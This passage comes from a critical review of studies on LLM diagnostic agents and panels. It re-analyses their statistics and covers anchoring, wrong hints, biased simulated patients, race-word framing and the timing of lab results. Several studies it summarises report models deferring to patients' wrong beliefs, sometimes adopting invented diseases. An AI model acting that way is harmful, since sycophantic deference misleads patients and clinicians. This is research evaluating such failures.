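Accepting either of two diagnoses raised the panels' scores, but probably not by much. In the preprint, the panel with the bias-checking agent got 64 of 80 answers right under this rule. Ke and colleagues report that its leading diagnosis alone was right in 57, although the rows of their table add up to 52, or 65%. In one respect, the comparison was stricter on the panels than on the doctors, who could each name three diagnoses.

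The doctors were also at a disadvantage because they worked alone, with no colleague to challenge them. Other doctors had already misdiagnosed the cases, so they were likely to be hard for doctors in particular. A reasoner that is no better overall but makes different mistakes would look good on such a set, just as doctors would look good on a set of GPT-4 Turbo's errors. Bousquet and Beltramin note that the doctors' low score left a lot of room for improvement. Each of the three doctors supplied a third of the human answers, so one unusually weak or strong doctor could shift the total considerably.

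The P values are too small because the calculation counts each run as a separate case. In the preprint, 15 of the 16 cases had the same result in all five runs, so repeating a case added very little information. If the 80 runs were separate patients, 64 correct answers would give a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 87% for the panel's accuracy. Counting each case once, with 13 of 16 solved, widens the interval to 57% to 93%.

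The same adjustment weakens the main comparison with the doctors. If the journal's runs clustered in the same way, 61 correct answers out of 80 are equivalent to about 12 correct cases out of 16. When that is compared with the doctors' 23 out of 48, Fisher's exact test, which Ke and colleagues used, gives a P value of about 0.08 instead of the 0.002 they reported. This check is rough because the doctors' answers also cluster by case, and a test that paired the answers for each case would be better. The panels may well have done better than the doctors, but the evidence is much weaker than the published P value suggests.

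The evidence for a difference between the panels is weaker still. The panel with the bias-checking agent beat the one with the specialist by six answers. Even if all the runs were independent, two equally good panels would differ by six or more answers over a third of the time. The runs are also clustered by case, so a single case that went the other way in all five runs would account for five of the six answers. The preprint gives 64 correct answers for what appears to be the same panel that scored 61 in the journal, a difference half as large as the gap between the panels.

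Nor can the study show what the devil's-advocate agent contributed, since all three panels had one. (Later studies test that role more directly.)

### When the first diagnosis is right

All 16 cases began with a wrong diagnosis, so the study measures how often a panel corrects an error but not how often it replaces a right diagnosis with a wrong one. The second rate matters at least as much in ordinary practice, because most first diagnoses are presumably right. Ke and colleagues cite an accuracy of 77% to 83% for ChatGPT in emergency medicine.

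Suppose 80 of 100 first diagnoses are right and a panel corrects 76% of the other 20, adding about 15 correct diagnoses. If the panel also overturns 15 of the 80 right ones (19%), there is no net gain. A panel that followed the preprint's instruction to exclude the first diagnosis would get all 80 of those cases wrong and finish with about 15 right out of 100.

A fairer replay would match each misdiagnosis with a similar patient whose first diagnosis was right, such as an elderly woman with a cough and breathlessness who really did have heart failure. The panel would be free to keep its first answer, and the researchers would count changes in both directions. Case reports are a poor source of such patients because doctors have little reason to publish a routine, correct diagnosis. Hospital records would be a better source. They would also avoid another problem with case reports, whose writers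 know the answer when they choose which details to include.

Two recent studies of single models count both corrections of wrong diagnoses and losses of right ones. One of them, *ROUNDS* (2026), tracks these changes as a model receives more clinical evidence. When a model gives up a right diagnosis after a clinician's suggestion, *ROUNDS* also records whether the model adopted the disease the clinician suggested. This helps distinguish deference from general uncertainty, which would be just as useful in a panel.

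In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a model acts as the clinician and a patient disputes its diagnosis. When the patient argued for the correct disease, between 6.7% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 51.9% (Llama-3.1-8B, a much older and smaller model) of conversations moved from a wrong diagnosis to the right one. A model that starts out wrong more often has more to correct, so a high share is not necessarily good. Most of the models adopted the correct disease more often than any incorrect one. The exception, Mistral-7B, accepted a made-up disease in 20.7% of conversations and the correct one in 19.7%. Its willingness to change would have looked like a strength if researchers had tested only cases where the patient was right.

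*Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (2026) tested what happens when people intervene at points where a panel's reasoning is liable to go wrong. Correct interventions made the panels more accurate and more stable, while incorrect or biased ones led them toward wrong diagnoses and increased disagreement among the agents.

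## Experiments on the first diagnosis and the order of opinions

The replayed misdiagnoses all began with a wrong diagnosis that the panel had to abandon, so replaying them could not show how strongly a first diagnosis anchors an agent. A researcher can measure this by running the same case many times and changing only which opinion comes first. The medical experiments closest to this design each carry out part of it.

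### One child, six orders of specialists

*Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simulates a clinic in which GPT-4o agents see the same child one after another and write to a shared medical record. The child is a seven-year-old girl who suddenly develops severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms, separation anxiety and changed handwriting after an infection. The agents have to judge whether the infection triggered the illness. One possible diagnosis is PANDAS, a proposed disorder in which the immune response to a streptococcal infection brings on psychiatric symptoms. Medical specialties have disagreed about PANDAS for decades, so the case has no agreed right answer, and an agent that believes more strongly in an infectious cause is not necessarily more accurate.

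Moore and colleagues had an agent playing the parent talk with one doctor agent at a time. After each visit, the doctor added a note to the record, and the researchers asked it off the record how strongly it believed in an infectious cause, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each run had 16 visits. A pediatrician came first, followed by a neurologist, a psychiatrist and a rheumatologist in one of the six possible orders, with three or four visits each. The pediatrician returned between specialists and for the last three visits. The researchers ran each order three times, for a total of 18 runs.

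Belief scores ranged from 3 to 8, and the pediatrician's belief in an infectious cause rose as the visits went on. Only one specialist, the rheumatologist, raised it significantly on first contact. After the pediatrician had consulted two of the three specialists, this belief was lower if the rheumatologist had not yet been consulted.

That result depends more on which specialists had spoken than on their order, because a pediatrician who hasn't heard from the rheumatologist has read less. If there were anchoring, the pediatrician's belief would stay lower because the skeptical neurologist spoke first, even after the pediatrician had heard from all three specialists. None of the four published comparisons tests this.

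One of the four directly compares different orders of visits. The rheumatologist considered an infectious cause more likely when the neurologist had come before the psychiatrist than when the psychiatrist had come first. Anchoring on the neurologist, the most skeptical of the specialists, should have had the opposite effect. Lab results may explain the difference. The simulator releases a result only after an agent requests the test, so changing the order of visits can also change what the next doctor finds in the record.

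Several of the differences have P values below 0.0001. These show that GPT-4o behaves consistently on this one synthetic child, but because the 18 runs repeat the same case, they don't show whether the differences would hold for other patients.

The finding closest to anchoring is Moore and colleagues' report that an early note strongly influenced later reasoning, even when later evidence contradicted it. They also report that hiding such notes weakened the effect, but they give no figures for either observation. A sample note from the pediatrician shows how this could happen. Its diagnosis codes are for obsessive-compulsive disorder and separation anxiety, while the possibility of an infection-related syndrome appears only further down in the text. A hurried reader would see a psychiatric case, much as the night doctor in the tuberculosis case saw a heart-failure patient.

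Hiding a note is a good test in principle because it leaves the later evidence in place. But the sample note also recorded a recent sore throat and a negative strep test, so hiding it would remove those facts along with the diagnosis. Deleting only the diagnosis codes would be a cleaner test.

The pediatrician's skepticism came from its instructions, not from an early note. The instructions told it to be cautious about overdiagnosis and described a guideline that does not endorse PANDAS as proven. An agent can therefore look anchored because of the role it was assigned. The wording of the researchers' question also affected its answers. When they asked for its stance on an infectious cause, the pediatrician was still skeptical after ten visits and only neutral after fifteen. But when they asked it to list likely diagnoses first, in an otherwise identical scenario, it put an infection-related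 syndrome at the top by the second visit.

### How an opening diagnosis steers the questions

An agent that interviews a patient also chooses what evidence to collect, so an early diagnosis can do harm even if the agent weighs every answer correctly. *MTDiag* (2026) illustrates this with an invented patient who has had a headache for three weeks. One examiner asks about scalp tenderness, pain on chewing and changes in vision, which are signs of giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. Another suspects migraine or a tension headache and asks only about those. The second examiner's evidence will support migraine because the questions left no way to find signs of anything else.

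*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in interviews with simulated patients who had up to four diseases at once. A doctor agent could ask up to 20 questions and was instructed not to stop after finding one likely diagnosis. One analysis covered 216 consultations by four open models, including Gemma-4 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in which the patient had a second disease as severe as the one behind the opening complaint. After every question, a separate model call listed the diagnoses that the transcript supported, without seeing the doctor agent's own ideas.

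| | Opening disease | Second disease |
|---|---|---|
| Median question at which it first appears | 4 | 11 |
| Never appears before the doctor stops | 31% | 46% |

The opening disease was on the list more often from the start, by 8 percentage points. The gap had grown to 16 points by the time the doctor stopped, after a median of 12 questions, and forcing the doctor to continue to 20 did not close it. Because the model reading the transcript was neutral, Kesmen and colleagues conclude that the doctor's choice of questions widened the gap.

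That is plausible but uncertain. The 95% interval is 3 to 13 points for the first gap and 2 to 29 for the second, so the gap may not have widened. The model that read the transcripts also saw the opening complaint first and could have anchored on it too.

In a second, better-controlled experiment, Kesmen and colleagues created 195 patients, each with two equally severe diseases, and had the doctor agent interview every patient twice. One interview opened with three findings from the first disease, and the other with three from the second. GPT-5.6 named the opening disease in 65% of interviews, the other disease in 32%, and both in only 17%. Because each disease came first in one of the two interviews, the gap cannot come from some diseases being easier to recognize. Gemma-4 showed a smaller gap, 58% against 41%.

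Even an unbiased doctor would do somewhat better on the opening disease, having received three of its findings without asking, so it helps to know how well the agent searched for the rest. In a set of respiratory cases, Kesmen and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 with a decision tree that always asks the question expected to reduce uncertainty most. They measured the information in each answer in bits, where one bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For patients with two diseases, the tree's questions yielded 0.53 bits on average and GPT-5.6's yielded 0.26.

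They then entered the answers collected by the tree and by GPT-5.6 into a fixed statistical model. The model assigned the true pair of diseases a probability of 76% using the tree's answers and 57% using GPT-5.6's, although GPT-5.6 had usually asked all 20 questions. With the full record, the probability was 81%. The tree followed a different sequence of questions when a second disease changed the answers, whereas GPT-5.6 mostly kept to the same sequence.

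Kesmen and colleagues also prove why a doctor who is confident in one diagnosis would see little point in asking about others. Suppose the doctor assumes that the patient has exactly one of n diseases, and gives its favorite a probability of 1 − ε, where ε is at most one half. The information it can expect from any yes-or-no question is then at most

h(ε) + ε log₂(n − 1), where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

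Their main set of cases has 49 diseases. At the 98.5% confidence of the double-counting panel described earlier, the limit is about 0.2 bits. At 80% the formula gives more than one bit, which is no limit because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. Overconfidence makes further questions look nearly worthless, just as it made the panel's test look worthless.

*CLIMB* tests a single doctor agent, not a panel. The patient really has both diseases, so the experiments show an agent missing a second disease rather than keeping a wrong diagnosis. The results would matter most for a panel that relies on one agent's interview, because every member would read the same one-sided record and discussion could not supply answers to questions nobody had asked. Specialists who could each question the patient might do better.

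Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues (2026), in *MeDxAgent*, varied when early diagnoses could influence the questions. In their GPT-4o system, one agent questions the patient and another lists three candidate diagnoses after each turn. The questioner normally does not see the list. In some versions, the researchers showed it the list from a certain turn onward and instructed it to ask questions that would separate the candidates. They tested each version on 4,421 cases.

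| Questioner sees the candidate diagnoses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never | 51.7% |
| From turn 10 | 52.8% |
| From turn 5 | 50.4% |
| From turn 2 | 34.7% |

The instruction was the same each time, so the harm came from applying it to candidates that rested on almost no evidence. The loss of 17 points, about 750 patients, is far too large to be due to chance. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether the system's final diagnosis was one of its turn-two candidates. The system also stopped as soon as a diagnosis reached 95% confidence, so stopping too early may account for part of the loss.

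Sanghvi and colleagues saw a similar problem when they added an agent that pointed out missing evidence. The patient answered "I don't know" less often, but accuracy fell from 52.8% to 50.6%. The researchers found that the new agent tended to ask for evidence that would confirm the leading diagnosis, so when that diagnosis was wrong, the system collected more information about the wrong disease.

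### Hints in the middle of a conversation

In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, Liu and colleagues inserted hints when a doctor agent's diagnosis was shifting. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1, and no people took part. The doctor agent talked with a patient agent for ten turns and could then consult a specialist agent for up to five, naming its best current diagnosis as it went. The researchers measured how similar each diagnosis was to the previous one and picked out the turns with the largest changes. At those turns, another agent standing in for a human colleague suggested a specialty and a group of diseases, such as dermatology and cutaneous cysts.

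Without a hint, the doctor was right in 50% of the main experiment's 50 cases. A correct hint raised accuracy to 56%, or 60% if it came with reasons, and a wrong hint lowered it to 48%. Liu and colleagues then gave wrong hints whose reasons imitated nine cognitive biases. The anchoring hint left accuracy at 50%, and the premature closure hint lowered it to 48%. With the other hints, accuracy ranged from 44% for overconfidence to 52% for judging by resemblance to a typical case.

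With 50 cases, each case accounts for two percentage points, so the largest drop amounts to three cases. Even if the overconfidence hint made three correct diagnoses wrong and corrected no wrong ones, an exact paired test would give a P value of 0.25.

The anchoring result doesn't show that the doctor agent resists anchoring, either. The instruction behind the hint was "The patient mentioned chest pain early, which dominates your thinking", and it was apparently the same for every case, whatever the patient's complaint. The hint also arrived after the doctor had formed an opinion, so it tested whether the doctor would accept a wrong suggestion rather than whether it would hold on to its first diagnosis.

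Wrong hints were much more harmful in a smaller experiment that limited them to one phase of the conversation. The experiment used 25 cases in which the doctor's diagnosis had shifted during both the patient interview and the consultation with the specialist.

| Hint | Patient interview only | Specialist consultation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Correct | 60% | 60% | 76% |
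| Correct, with reasons | 64% | 52% | 60% |
| Wrong | 32% | 40% | 40% |
| Wrong, with reasons | 32% | 48% | 36% |

A wrong hint during the patient interview reduced the number of correct diagnoses from 15 to 8. If seven diagnoses changed from correct to wrong and none changed from wrong to correct, the P value is 0.016. If nine changed to wrong and two to correct, it is 0.065. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. In the same table, a correct hint with reasons, given during the specialist consultation, reduced the number of correct diagnoses by two.

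The doctor's top five diagnoses included the right disease in 72% of cases, with or without the wrong hint. The hint seems to have pushed the right disease down the list rather than off it. A synthesizer that received only each agent's leading diagnosis would have no evidence that the disease was still on the list.

Liu and colleagues also gave hints at a fixed point, right after the patient interview, in 1,061 scenarios. Here wrong hints did not lower accuracy, which was 25.4% without a hint, 26.9% with a wrong hint and 29.7% with a wrong hint that gave reasons. A correct hint with reasons produced only slightly higher accuracy, at 30.2%. Perhaps any prompt to reconsider helped a little. The difference between the two experiments could mean that an agent is easier to mislead while its diagnosis is shifting, but they used different sets of cases, so it could also have other causes.

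Liu and colleagues report that the doctor tended to finish earlier after a correct hint and sometimes skipped the specialist. They call this drawback premature closure but give no counts. Wrong hints led to more tests and more disagreement with the specialist. The doctor may have been checking each hint against the case and stopping early only if it fit well. This is sensible up to a point, but a wrong diagnosis that fits well, such as heart failure in a breathless elderly woman, could also end the search.

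The paper's abstract reports that correct hints improved accuracy by up to 40% and that wrong or biased hints lowered it by up to 6%. The 6% matches the overconfidence hint, which took accuracy from 50% to 44%, but the abstract omits the 28-point drop shown in the tables for the 25-case experiment.

The nearest match for the 40% is a comparison of 60% accuracy with a baseline of 19%, supposedly in another set of 25 cases. Accuracy on 25 cases can only be a multiple of 4%, so it cannot be 19%. That baseline would fit 4 correct out of 21, the size of a different set of cases in the paper. Accuracy was far above this baseline even with wrong hints, which also suggests that the baseline comes from other patients. The largest gain from a correct hint was 10 points in the 50-case experiment and 16 points in the table above.

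### Telling anchoring from suggestibility

A suggestible agent gives too much weight to other people's opinions whether they come early or late. To distinguish this from anchoring, a researcher has to present the same opinion early in some runs and late in others.

The 25-case experiment includes a rough version of this comparison. A wrong hint reduced the number of correct diagnoses by seven when given during the patient interview and by five when given during the later consultation. When the hint came with reasons, the reductions were seven and three. The earlier hints had the larger effect, as expected under anchoring, but the differences are only two and four cases, and the hinting agent wrote new text each time. The results are therefore mainly evidence of suggestibility.

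*MeDxAgent* gives stronger evidence that early diagnoses are especially harmful, because the same instruction was harmful at turn two but not at turn ten. Together, *MeDxAgent* and *CLIMB* suggest that one way early diagnoses do harm is by affecting which questions are asked.

GPT-5.6 also made errors with evidence it already had. Given the full record of the respiratory cases, it often failed to name both diseases, although a fixed classifier recovered most pairs from the same record. Anchoring on the opening disease does not fully explain this, because GPT-5.6 sometimes failed to name that disease too. When Kesmen and colleagues gave it the decision tree's answers, it named the opening disease 11 points less often if the patient also had a second one, while the classifier named it 2 points less often. The early notes in *Ask WhAI* may show that an early opinion distorted how a group of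 agents interpreted later evidence, but without figures the size of the effect is unknown.

An agent can also return to a diagnosis for reasons unrelated to what anyone said first. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, had three agents rank possible diseases for a list of symptoms over five rounds, with each agent seeing one neighbor's previous answer. They described each agent's belief in a disease with this rule:

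new belief = belief + α × (neighbor's belief − belief) + β × (anchor − belief)

The anchor here is a hidden belief that the researchers estimate from the agent's behavior, and it may differ from the agent's first answer. For Llama-3.1-70B, β averaged 0.34. Suppose an agent with this β and its neighbor both give a disease a 40% probability, while the agent's anchor is 80%. The agent's belief would rise to about 54% in one round, though nobody had argued for the disease.

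With Llama, this rule predicted new runs much better than a version that pulled each agent back to its own first answer (R² of 0.44 against 0.04, where 1 is perfect prediction). With Qwen3-32B it did no better, and with gpt-oss-20b far worse. Pokharel and Dantu used only ten cases and did not vary who spoke first. Still, an agent that keeps returning to heart failure may do so because the model tends to diagnose heart failure in such patients, whatever its first answer was. A researcher can rule this out by assigning the first diagnosis at random.

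A decisive experiment would start by keeping the evidence the same in every version of a case. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) found that giving single models the same findings in a different order changed between 29% and 53% of final outcomes, so every version has to present its findings in the same order. The agents should also have the same ability to request extra tests in every version. *Beyond the Individual* (2026) describes a system that could be adapted for this, because it completes and locks the patient's notes before its specialists make their separate diagnoses.

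The researcher would then change only the timing of one opinion. In one version, a colleague names heart failure before the panel reads about the infliximab and the CT scan. In the other, the colleague says the same words afterward, so both panels end up with the same information. If the agents are only suggestible, they should choose heart failure about equally often in both versions, or more often when the opinion comes last. If they are anchored, they should choose it more often when the opinion comes first. Outside medicine, Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) found in *Beyond Inefficiency* that the agent that spoke first in a one-on-one debate won 58% to 69% of the time.

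The experiment would also need reruns with no planted opinion, since the GPT-4o agents that Hao et al. tested changed many of their answers without any input from colleagues. In other runs, the colleague should name the correct disease, to test whether a correct early opinion helps as much as a wrong one hurts.

Fifty cases would not be enough. The researcher would need about 155 to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in accuracy, assuming a fifth of the cases switch between right and wrong when the opinion changes place in the order. A further set of runs could let the agents order their own tests, which would show how much of the harm comes from evidence that nobody collected.

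## Experiments on how the case is presented

The agents in a panel usually start from the same written case, so its wording can influence all of them before any agent offers an opinion. A case may mislead because it resembles a familiar disease, because the patient is already convinced of a diagnosis, or because of a word or an order of findings that should make no difference. Only the last is a framing effect in the strict sense, since the facts stay the same. A patient's belief adds no finding, though it may carry some information. In experiments that use a familiar disease, the experimenter changes a fact in the case, and an agent errs if it still gives the familiar diagnosis.

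### A familiar picture with one detail changed

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases for *MedEinst*, which tests models for the Einstellung effect. In psychology, this means sticking with a familiar solution after the problem has changed. The effect resembles anchoring, but the model anchors on its own picture of a typical patient rather than on something a colleague said.

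One pair of cases describes a 22-year-old man with sudden, stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath, a racing heart and low blood oxygen. He smokes and has a family history of pneumothorax. In the control version, he has also had a pneumothorax himself, and the correct diagnosis is another one. The trap version replaces his past pneumothorax with a past deep vein thrombosis, a clot that can travel to the lungs, so the correct diagnosis becomes pulmonary embolism. The rest of the case is identical, including the family history. The model in the example diagnosed pneumothorax in both versions.

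The intended answer is debatable. A past clot makes an embolism more likely, but a young smoker with this family history could still have a collapsed lung, and a careful doctor would X-ray his chest. Chen and colleagues also built a diagnostic agent that, in its published reasoning, mistakenly treats the past clot as ruling out a collapsed lung. They did check the pairs by requiring at least two of three language models to agree with the intended answer and having four physicians review a sample of 1,500 pairs, of which 96.1% passed.

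The main measure is the bias trap rate:

bias trap rate = pairs where the model gives the control diagnosis to both versions / pairs where it diagnoses the control version correctly

If a model gets 100 control versions right and repeats the same diagnosis in 43 of the trap versions, its rate is 43%, whatever it answers in the other 57. The table also breaks down those other answers, using the published accuracies.

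| Model or panel | Control version right | Of those: trap version right | Same diagnosis repeated | Some other diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45.0% | 16% | 66% | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 29% | 43% | 27% |
| MDAgents panel on Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 35% | 40% | 25% |
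| DyLAN panel on Qwen3-32B | 32.1% | 25% | 42% | 33% |

All of these models date from 2025. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose patients for whom the correct disease and its nearest rival had almost equal probabilities in the source data, which helps explain the models' seemingly poor accuracy on the control versions.

They conclude that stronger models are more easily trapped because these models have learned the typical pictures too well. The split suggests a milder reading, since GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B all recognized the changed disease in 29% of the pairs that count. GPT-5 has a higher trap rate because it gave the original disease more often when it was wrong, while the other two models' wrong answers were spread over more diseases. In over a third of GPT-5's errors, its written reasoning never mentioned the decisive detail. A panel might help with that kind of error,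 since one agent that notices the past clot can point it out to the others.

Using MDAgents with Qwen3-32B in every role lowered accuracy on the control versions from 40.3% to 29.7% and the share of all pairs with both versions right from 11.9% to 10.3%. Chen and colleagues write that such panels amplify the bias, but the trap rate fell slightly, from 43.5% to 40.3%. That drop may not be an improvement, because the panel got fewer control versions right and the two rates therefore come from different sets of pairs. Some of the panel's answers may also have involved no discussion, because MDAgents sends simple cases to a single agent.

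### A patient who has already decided

Three studies gave a doctor agent a patient with a fixed idea, but none tested a panel. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) used four agents, only one of which made diagnoses. The others played the patient, supplied test results and marked the answer. The researchers wrote biases into the instructions of either the doctor or the patient. For example, a patient might be convinced by internet research that the symptoms meant cancer, or a doctor might have recently seen a similar patient with a particular disease.

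GPT-4 (June 2023 version) diagnosed 52% of the cases correctly without instructions to simulate bias. Its accuracy averaged 48% when the patient had a cognitive bias and 50.3% when the doctor had one. Mixtral-8x7B, a weaker open model, fell from 37% to 35% with biased patients and to 29% when it was told to be biased itself. Schmidgall and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 sometimes refused the role, openly declining in 25 of 215 conversations about gender bias. Its small drop in accuracy as a biased doctor may therefore be due as much to not following the instructions as to sound reasoning. The biased patients are the fairer test because the doctor agent had to deal with someone else's fixed idea.

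Simulated patients had a stronger effect in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026). For each of 1,273 four-option medical exam questions, the researchers chose the most tempting wrong option as the patient's belief. A patient agent then described the case over three rounds, stressing whatever supported that belief and playing down the rest. In a neutral version, the patient described everything evenly. The doctor model then chose one of the four options.

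The researchers also gave the finished conversation to a second model, o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. o1-mini never spoke to the patient or the first model, so this was not a debate. The last column of the table shows how many points accuracy still fell with a biased patient when o1-mini gave the answer.

| Model talking to the patient | Neutral patient | Biased patient | Points lost | Points lost when o1-mini answers |
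|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 | 11.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 | 12.5 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than random guessing, and 81% of its errors matched the patient's belief, compared with the third expected by chance. The share was 47% even for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most resistant model by this measure. The patient agent insisted on its belief throughout, so Zuo and colleagues regard the experiment as a stress test that may overstate the effect of ordinary patients. The models are also from an older generation.

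Three changes to the doctor's instructions affected accuracy differently. Telling the model to consider all relevant medical aspects raised every model's accuracy by 2.5 to 5.5 points, though an instruction to think more broadly might help with any patient, biased or not. Warning the model about patients' biases changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +7.8 points. Asking it to separate objective facts from subjective statements step by step raised accuracy by at most 2.5 points and lowered it by as much as 7, perhaps because a biased patient's complaints are also real symptoms.

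The handover to o1-mini raised accuracy with biased patients by 10 to 39 points for every model except GPT-4o, which lost one point. Zuo and colleagues credit it with recovering up to 139% of the accuracy lost to bias. But o1-mini was already a better diagnostician than most of these models, and it raised accuracy with neutral patients too. Bias lowered o1-mini's accuracy by only 2.1 points when it interviewed the patient itself, but by 5.5 to 14.8 points when it worked from another model's interview. Some of the patient's bias had evidently passed into the interview record, and o1-mini could not fully correct for it.

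*The Patient Is Always Right?*, from October 2026, varied how wrong the patient's belief was. Each of nine models first read a case and ranked five diagnoses. Over three more turns, the patient insisted on one disease without reporting any new symptoms. The disease was a close alternative to the correct diagnosis, an unrelated disease, or an invented one such as "Avernex syndrome". On average across the models, the disease the patient insisted on became the leading diagnosis in 23.2% of all conversations and in 32.1% of those where it was a close alternative.

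The newest models did better. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the close alternative in 10.7% of conversations and an invented disease in none. GPT-5.6 Luna adopted the close alternative in 15.7% and an invented disease in 2.8%. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from 2025, adopted the invented disease in half of conversations, and MedGemma-27B, a medically trained version of it, did so in 26%. These figures are for models with extended reasoning switched off.

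Counting only the conversations in which the model adopted the patient's belief misses much of the damage, since in another 19.5% the model moved to a third diagnosis that nobody had suggested. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations about a close alternative, far more often than it accepted the patient's idea. When the patient expressed doubt without naming a disease, the diagnosis changed in 65% of conversations on average. Pressure alone therefore explains much of the apparent willingness to believe the patient. In this study the patient stated the belief after the model had made a diagnosis, whereas Zuo's patients slanted the story from the start, so Zuo's experiment is the better guide to what happens when the patient's theory is already in the notes that a panel receives.

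### One word, and the place of the laboratory results

In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) took 120 real emergency-department cases and wrote versions that differed only in one added word, the patient's race, so that "a 47-year-old male" became "a 47-year-old Black male" or "a 47-year-old White male". Five agents running on the same model assigned each patient a triage level from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). They then read each other's decisions and revised their own over two rounds, and a synthesizer gave the final level. The experiment tested judgments of urgency rather than diagnosis, but it shows how a panel responds when every agent receives the same irrelevant word.

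The researchers tested five open models, including Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with four arrangements for which agents could read which others' messages. They ran each of the 20 combinations three times. In 57 of the 60 runs, the versions with Black patients received more urgent triage on average, and in the other three there was no difference.

The effect was consistent but small. In about 7,200 comparisons, the panel rated the Black version more urgent 438 times and the White version more urgent 121 times. Both versions received the same level in the other 92%. The average gap was 0.044 levels, equivalent to moving 44 of every 1,000 patients up one level. The 60 runs are not independent evidence, because they all reuse the same 120 patients.

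The order of the findings can also affect how soon a model commits to an answer. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) split exam cases into ten parts and gave them to GPT-5 mini one at a time. The model first saw the question and answer options and was told to wait until it had enough information to answer. The researchers placed the laboratory results in the second, fifth or tenth part.

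When laboratory results came second, GPT-5 mini gave its first answer at that point in 75% of cases, compared with 13.9% when they came fifth and 8.3% when they came tenth. Fang and colleagues describe laboratory results as a lure that sets off early answers. When the results came second, the rate was 88% for diseases whose diagnosis depends heavily on the laboratory, such as blood disorders, and answering then may have been reasonable. The rate was 45.5% for other diseases, where the early answers were also more often wrong.

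The fall from 75% to 13.9% exaggerates the effect of position, however, because GPT-5 mini tended to answer early anyway. In a set of nine-part cases, it first answered after 3.7 parts on average, so it had often answered by the fifth part, and late results could no longer trigger a first answer. A better comparison would be how often it answers at the second part when that part contains something else. The numbers are also small, since all the percentages fit a group of 36 cases (27, 5 and 3 of them), although the researchers started from 249 cases with laboratory results.

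This experiment used a single model. A panel that receives a case in stages, as a hospital team does, might behave the same way if every agent is swayed by the same result. The order in which laboratory results arrive would then matter more than the specialists' speaking order, discussed in the previous section.

### What discussion does to a frame that every agent shares

In the triage experiment, discussion left the average gap between the Black and White versions almost unchanged. Before the agents read each other's decisions, the gap, taken from the median of the five answers, averaged 0.044 levels over the 20 combinations. After two rounds and the synthesizer's decision, the average was still 0.044. The gap grew in 12 combinations, shrank in seven and stayed the same in one.

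Wang and colleagues emphasize that every model had at least one arrangement in which the gap grew or held steady, and that this arrangement differed from model to model. Much of this variation is probably noise. Mistral's gap ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four arrangements before any discussion, when the arrangement could not yet have had an effect. Differences of this size after discussion are therefore weak evidence that one arrangement is better than another.

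In one case, discussion removed the disagreement among agents without changing the gap between the White and Black versions. The patient was a 47-year-old man with a previous cardiac arrest who had a fever two days after a procedure. All five Qwen agents chose level 3 for the White version. For the Black version, three chose level 2 and two chose level 3. After one round, those two had switched to level 2, making the panel unanimous. The median was level 2 from the start, so discussion did not change the outcome, but it removed the only sign that the case was borderline.

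A simple vote can reduce the effect of a weak frame and increase the effect of a strong one. If a word has a 20% chance of changing each of five agents' answers, independently of the others, it changes the majority's answer only 6% of the time. If the chance is 60%, it changes the majority's answer 68% of the time. Agents running on the same model tend to make the same errors, as in the shared-misconception calculation, so voting filters out fewer of them.

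Mixing models may help a little. Wang and colleagues also ran a panel with one agent from each of the five model families. Its gap averaged 0.044 before discussion and 0.017 after. This is the best sign of dilution in the study, but it comes from three runs with one arrangement, and in one run the gap did not change.

Corrections near the end of the process did not work. The researchers instructed the synthesizer to ignore race and, in a separate test, removed the race word from the text it read. Neither change moved the gap by more than about 0.02 in any combination, sometimes widening it and sometimes narrowing it. By then the word had already affected the agents' triage levels and test orders, which the synthesizer was combining. A similar warning given to every agent and the synthesizer widened the gap in 17 of 20 combinations. Deleting the word before any agent read the case necessarily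 eliminated the gap, because the two versions were then identical.

The researchers prefer a panel in which each agent reads a different version of the case, with the patient described as White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or of unspecified race. They report that this cut the gap by 67% to 94% when every agent could read all the others' responses. That figure compares agents within one panel, because the panel makes only one decision per patient. The panel's final decision cannot depend on the patient's race, because the panel always reads all the versions. Deleting race from the case also prevents this dependence, and was about as accurate.

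Together with the MDAgents result, this suggests that discussion mostly preserves the agents' initial framing, and neither experiment shows that discussion strongly amplifies it. An agent given an unslanted version of the case can contribute something that another agent reading the slanted version cannot, though no study here tested this for diagnosis.

### When a descriptor should change the answer

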